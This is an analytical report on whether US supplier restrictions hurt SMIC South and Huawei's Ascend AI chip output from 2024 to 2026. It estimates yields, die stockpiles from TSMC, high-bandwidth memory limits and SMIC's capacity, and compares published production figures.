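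Lithography is still one of the weakest areas of China's chip equipment industry. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a Shanghai company had begun large-scale production of immersion machines, the type SMIC uses in place of EUV. ASML's shares fell more than 7% on the news, according to China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026). If the machines work well enough, a ban on ASML's sales and servicing would hurt much less. But engineers quoted in the same article warned that getting a new machine to work on a production line without ruining too many chips takes years.

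## What happened to Huawei's Ascend output

There is no public evidence that the letters caused the three-to-nine-month interruption at SMIC South that Shon-Roy of Techcet thought possible. No known report describes idle lines at the plant, and Huawei's Ascend output seems to have grown since then. But outsiders could easily have missed a stoppage, and Huawei had another source of dies.

The forecast Shon-Roy gave to Alper and Freifeld also applied only to a sudden cutoff. For SMIC South the loss was more gradual, because many suppliers had left before the letters and SMIC had already been on the Entity List for three years. SMIC had time to fill its warehouses and test other suppliers' products.

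### SMIC South in SMIC's accounts

SMIC's *2024 Annual Report* gives revenue of $8.03 billion, up 27% from 2023. SMIC sold 36.7% more wafers that year and used 85.6% of its capacity, according to TechNode's *SMIC's 2024 revenue hits record high but net profit declines* (2025). These figures cover the whole group. The annual report lists SMIC South as a subsidiary but gives no separate sales or output for it.

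A stoppage at one plant could be hard to see in such totals. If SMIC South had reached its old target of 35,000 wafers a month, a three-month stop would have cut output by 105,000 wafers, or about 3% of what SMIC sold in 2024 once its smaller wafers are converted to the same size. In its report on SMIC's fourth quarter, Reuters wrote that advanced work such as Huawei's phone chips brought in only a marginal part of the company's revenue.

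The effect on finished chips would also have been delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If SMIC South had started no wafers from January to March 2024, Huawei would have run short of new chips around September. The shortage could have come sooner if the missing material was needed for a late production step, because half-finished wafers would have been stuck too.

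### From wafers to finished chips

When a plant runs out of a chemical or a filter, it processes fewer wafers or spoils more of them. Either way it ends up with fewer working dies. A packaging company then mounts the good dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, needs two processor dies and eight of the memory stacks Huawei had stockpiled, so roughly

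finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies / 2) and (HBM stacks / 8)

A loss of dies therefore reduces the number of finished chips only when Huawei has enough memory to use them.

The research group Epoch AI puts the area of each 910C die at about 665 square millimetres. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a common approximation is

good dies per wafer = yield × [πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)]

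The first term in the brackets divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size. At a yield of 40%, about 32 of them work, which is enough for 16 packages.

Suppose SMIC South was starting 1,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips. This is a round number for illustration, and nobody outside the companies knows the real one. A three-month stop would then mean about 48,000 fewer packages, and a nine-month stop about 144,000 fewer. Those figures assume that every package works, but industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that only about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, according to Zafar in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At that rate, the loss would be about 36,000 to 108,000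 working packages.

The 40% yield comes from a February 2025 Financial Times report, cited by both TrendForce (2025) and Tsai and Li. According to that report, the yield had doubled from 20% in a year, making the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%. Other sources gave lower figures for the 910C. In November 2024, Reuters' sources put its yield at about 20% and that of the older 910B at about 50%, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). In spring 2025, a Mizuho Securities analyst estimated about 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), which took the figure from another news site.

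Yield may not mean the same thing in every source. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* notes that if four chips in five have defects, some of the defective ones may still be usable with a few cores switched off or at a lower speed. At a true yield of 20%, the losses in the illustration would be half as large.

### Dies made by TSMC

Huawei also had a large stock of Ascend dies from Taiwan. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, puts the stock at more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, which Huawei obtained in violation of export controls. Government sources told CSIS it was more than 2 million. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. Epoch AI also cites a teardown that found TSMC dies inside the 910C.

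The stock was large compared with Huawei's sales. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each. For 2025 they expected 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. That comes to about 2 million dies over the two years, counting all the 2024 chips as 910Bs. Even if a quarter of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed only about 2.6 million.

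On these estimates, Huawei had enough dies from TSMC to make every Ascend chip it shipped in 2024 and 2025 without any from SMIC South. It didn't rely on TSMC's dies alone, because SMIC was also making Ascend dies and some of TSMC's may have arrived too late for the 2024 chips. Even so, a stoppage of several months at SMIC South need not have reduced the number of chips Huawei finished.

### Output from 2024 to 2026

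Most published figures for Ascend output are plans or outside estimates, and some count dies while others count finished chips. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, and 100,000 of a new four-die chip. Together these need 1.6 million dies, the total Bloomberg gave. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the totals included dies already in inventory, so they don't measure what SMIC would make that year.

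In March, two unnamed people told Reuters (2026) that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, a newer chip, during the year. Tom's Hardware repeated the number, and Epoch AI took it from there for its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of that estimate is therefore Huawei's own plan. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report, but that report also gave Huawei's expected shipments, so the agreement adds less support than it seems to.

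Zafar's headline has the same number, 750,000, for a different reason. CSIS estimated that TSMC's 2 million dies could make 1 million 910Cs, and 750,000 is 75% of that.

| Year | Source | Kind of figure | Finished chips | Dies |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | TrendForce, from the Financial Times | Reported output | 200,000 (910B) | – |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | Estimate | 507,000 | – |
| 2025 | TrendForce, from the Financial Times | Plan | 400,000 (100,000 of them 910C) | – |
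| 2025 | TechNode, from Mizuho | Forecast | 700,000 | – |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Estimate during the year | 805,000 | – |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | Estimate | 800,000 | – |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | Projection, with inventory | about 300,000 (910C only) | up to 1 million |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | Plan, with inventory | 600,000 (910C), 100,000 (four-die chip) | up to 1.6 million |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | Forecast, with Chinese-made HBM only | 250,000–300,000 (910C) | – |
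| 2026 | Reuters | Plan | 750,000 (950PR only) | – |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Estimate | 1.5 million | – |

Output levels are very uncertain. The two figures for 2024 differ by a factor of two and a half, and Bloomberg's 2025 figure for the 910C is less than half of SemiAnalysis's. The direction is clearer for 2025, since both sources that cover 2024 and 2025 show output rising. For 2026, Bloomberg and Epoch AI show a further rise, but Patel and colleagues expected a fall unless Huawei could get smuggled memory.

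Huawei publishes no annual count of Ascend chips, but its executives gave some clues in September 2026. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company had delivered more than 1,000 "supernodes", which are large systems of linked 910C chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). Xu said the design links 384 chips. If every system was full size, Huawei delivered at least 384,000 910Cs in them, which is consistent with the estimates in the table but doesn't show which is right. Another rotating chairman, David Wang, also spoke of more than 1,000 supernodes but gave no breakdown of shipments, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

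Xu said that Huawei was supplying as many chips as it could produce and still fell far short of Chinese demand. Not many 950PRs had reached the market yet, and the 950DT, a version for training AI models, would not ship in volume until around the end of the year or early 2027. Huawei had always planned to ship most of its 950PRs in the second half of 2026, so it could still reach 750,000, but Xu's remarks give reason to doubt it. Xu expected the supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029 worldwide, and perhaps later in China.

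Xu blamed an industry unprepared for the surge in AI demand and urged suppliers to expand faster. In the reported interview, Xu didn't mention SMIC South or a shortage of American materials. When Huawei cut the size of a future supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096, analysts cited in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) pointed to limited chip production and limited HBM supply.

### High-bandwidth memory

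Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had identified memory as the main limit a year earlier. They wrote that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of these in the month between Washington's announcement of HBM controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would have to leave some of them unused for lack of memory. If they were right, SMIC South could have made somewhat fewer dies that year without reducing Ascend shipments.

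Epoch AI also concluded that HBM is the limit on Huawei's production in 2026. It expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out that year, and estimates that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC can supply enough for only about 240,000 950DTs. Huawei gets around the shortage mainly by building the 950PR with slower memory that is easier to obtain. The rest of the 1.5 million are 430,000 910Cs, which use stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

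Even 1.5 million chips would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, the American company that dominates the world market. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and gets

880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

so it expects Huawei to produce under 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. At the extremes of its confidence intervals the share reaches 6%. The comparison uses the chips' peak speed on paper, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei does worse in practice because its software is less mature. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's share could stay at about 1% through 2028.

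The memory shortage behind this gap comes from the later HBM controls and the slow start of Chinese production, not from the 2023 letters, which suspended sales to a plant that makes processor dies. The letters could matter more if Huawei used less memory per die, because it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

### Capacity and yield at SMIC

The growth in output doesn't show that the letters failed either, because SMIC has been adding machines. Patel and colleagues forecast that its capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called the estimate conservative. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000, a fivefold increase over two years, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000. According to Zafar, industry sources told CSIS that part of the growth came from American machines. Two Chinese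 firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought the machines legally after telling the suppliers they would use them only to make older kinds of chip, and sold them to SMIC in early 2025.

If SMIC has anything like this capacity, it can make far more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for, although some of the published calculations are wrong. Patel and colleagues wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would give millions of Ascend dies per month, but at 80 dies a wafer, the total is 1.6 million even with no defects. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* has "annually" instead, which is correct because 20,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield give about 7.7 million dies a year.

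SMIC could also have protected Ascend from a shortage by making fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues said SMIC gave only a small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend in 2025 because the smaller phone processors were better business.

Higher yield could also have hidden a loss of wafers. If yield really doubled from 20% to 40% in the year after the letters, SMIC South could have processed half as many wafers and still delivered the same number of good dies.

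Huawei has since made the dies smaller as well. Epoch AI puts the two in the Ascend 950 at about 400 square millimetres each, and thinks Huawei shrank them to improve the yield, which falls exponentially as the area grows. If defects were as common as in the earlier example, the yield would rise to

0.4^(400/665) ≈ 58%

and a wafer would give about 83 good dies, enough for 41 packages instead of 16. The real gain may be different, because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process. But with a gain of that size, Huawei could package as many chips as before even if SMIC South had lost more than half its wafers.
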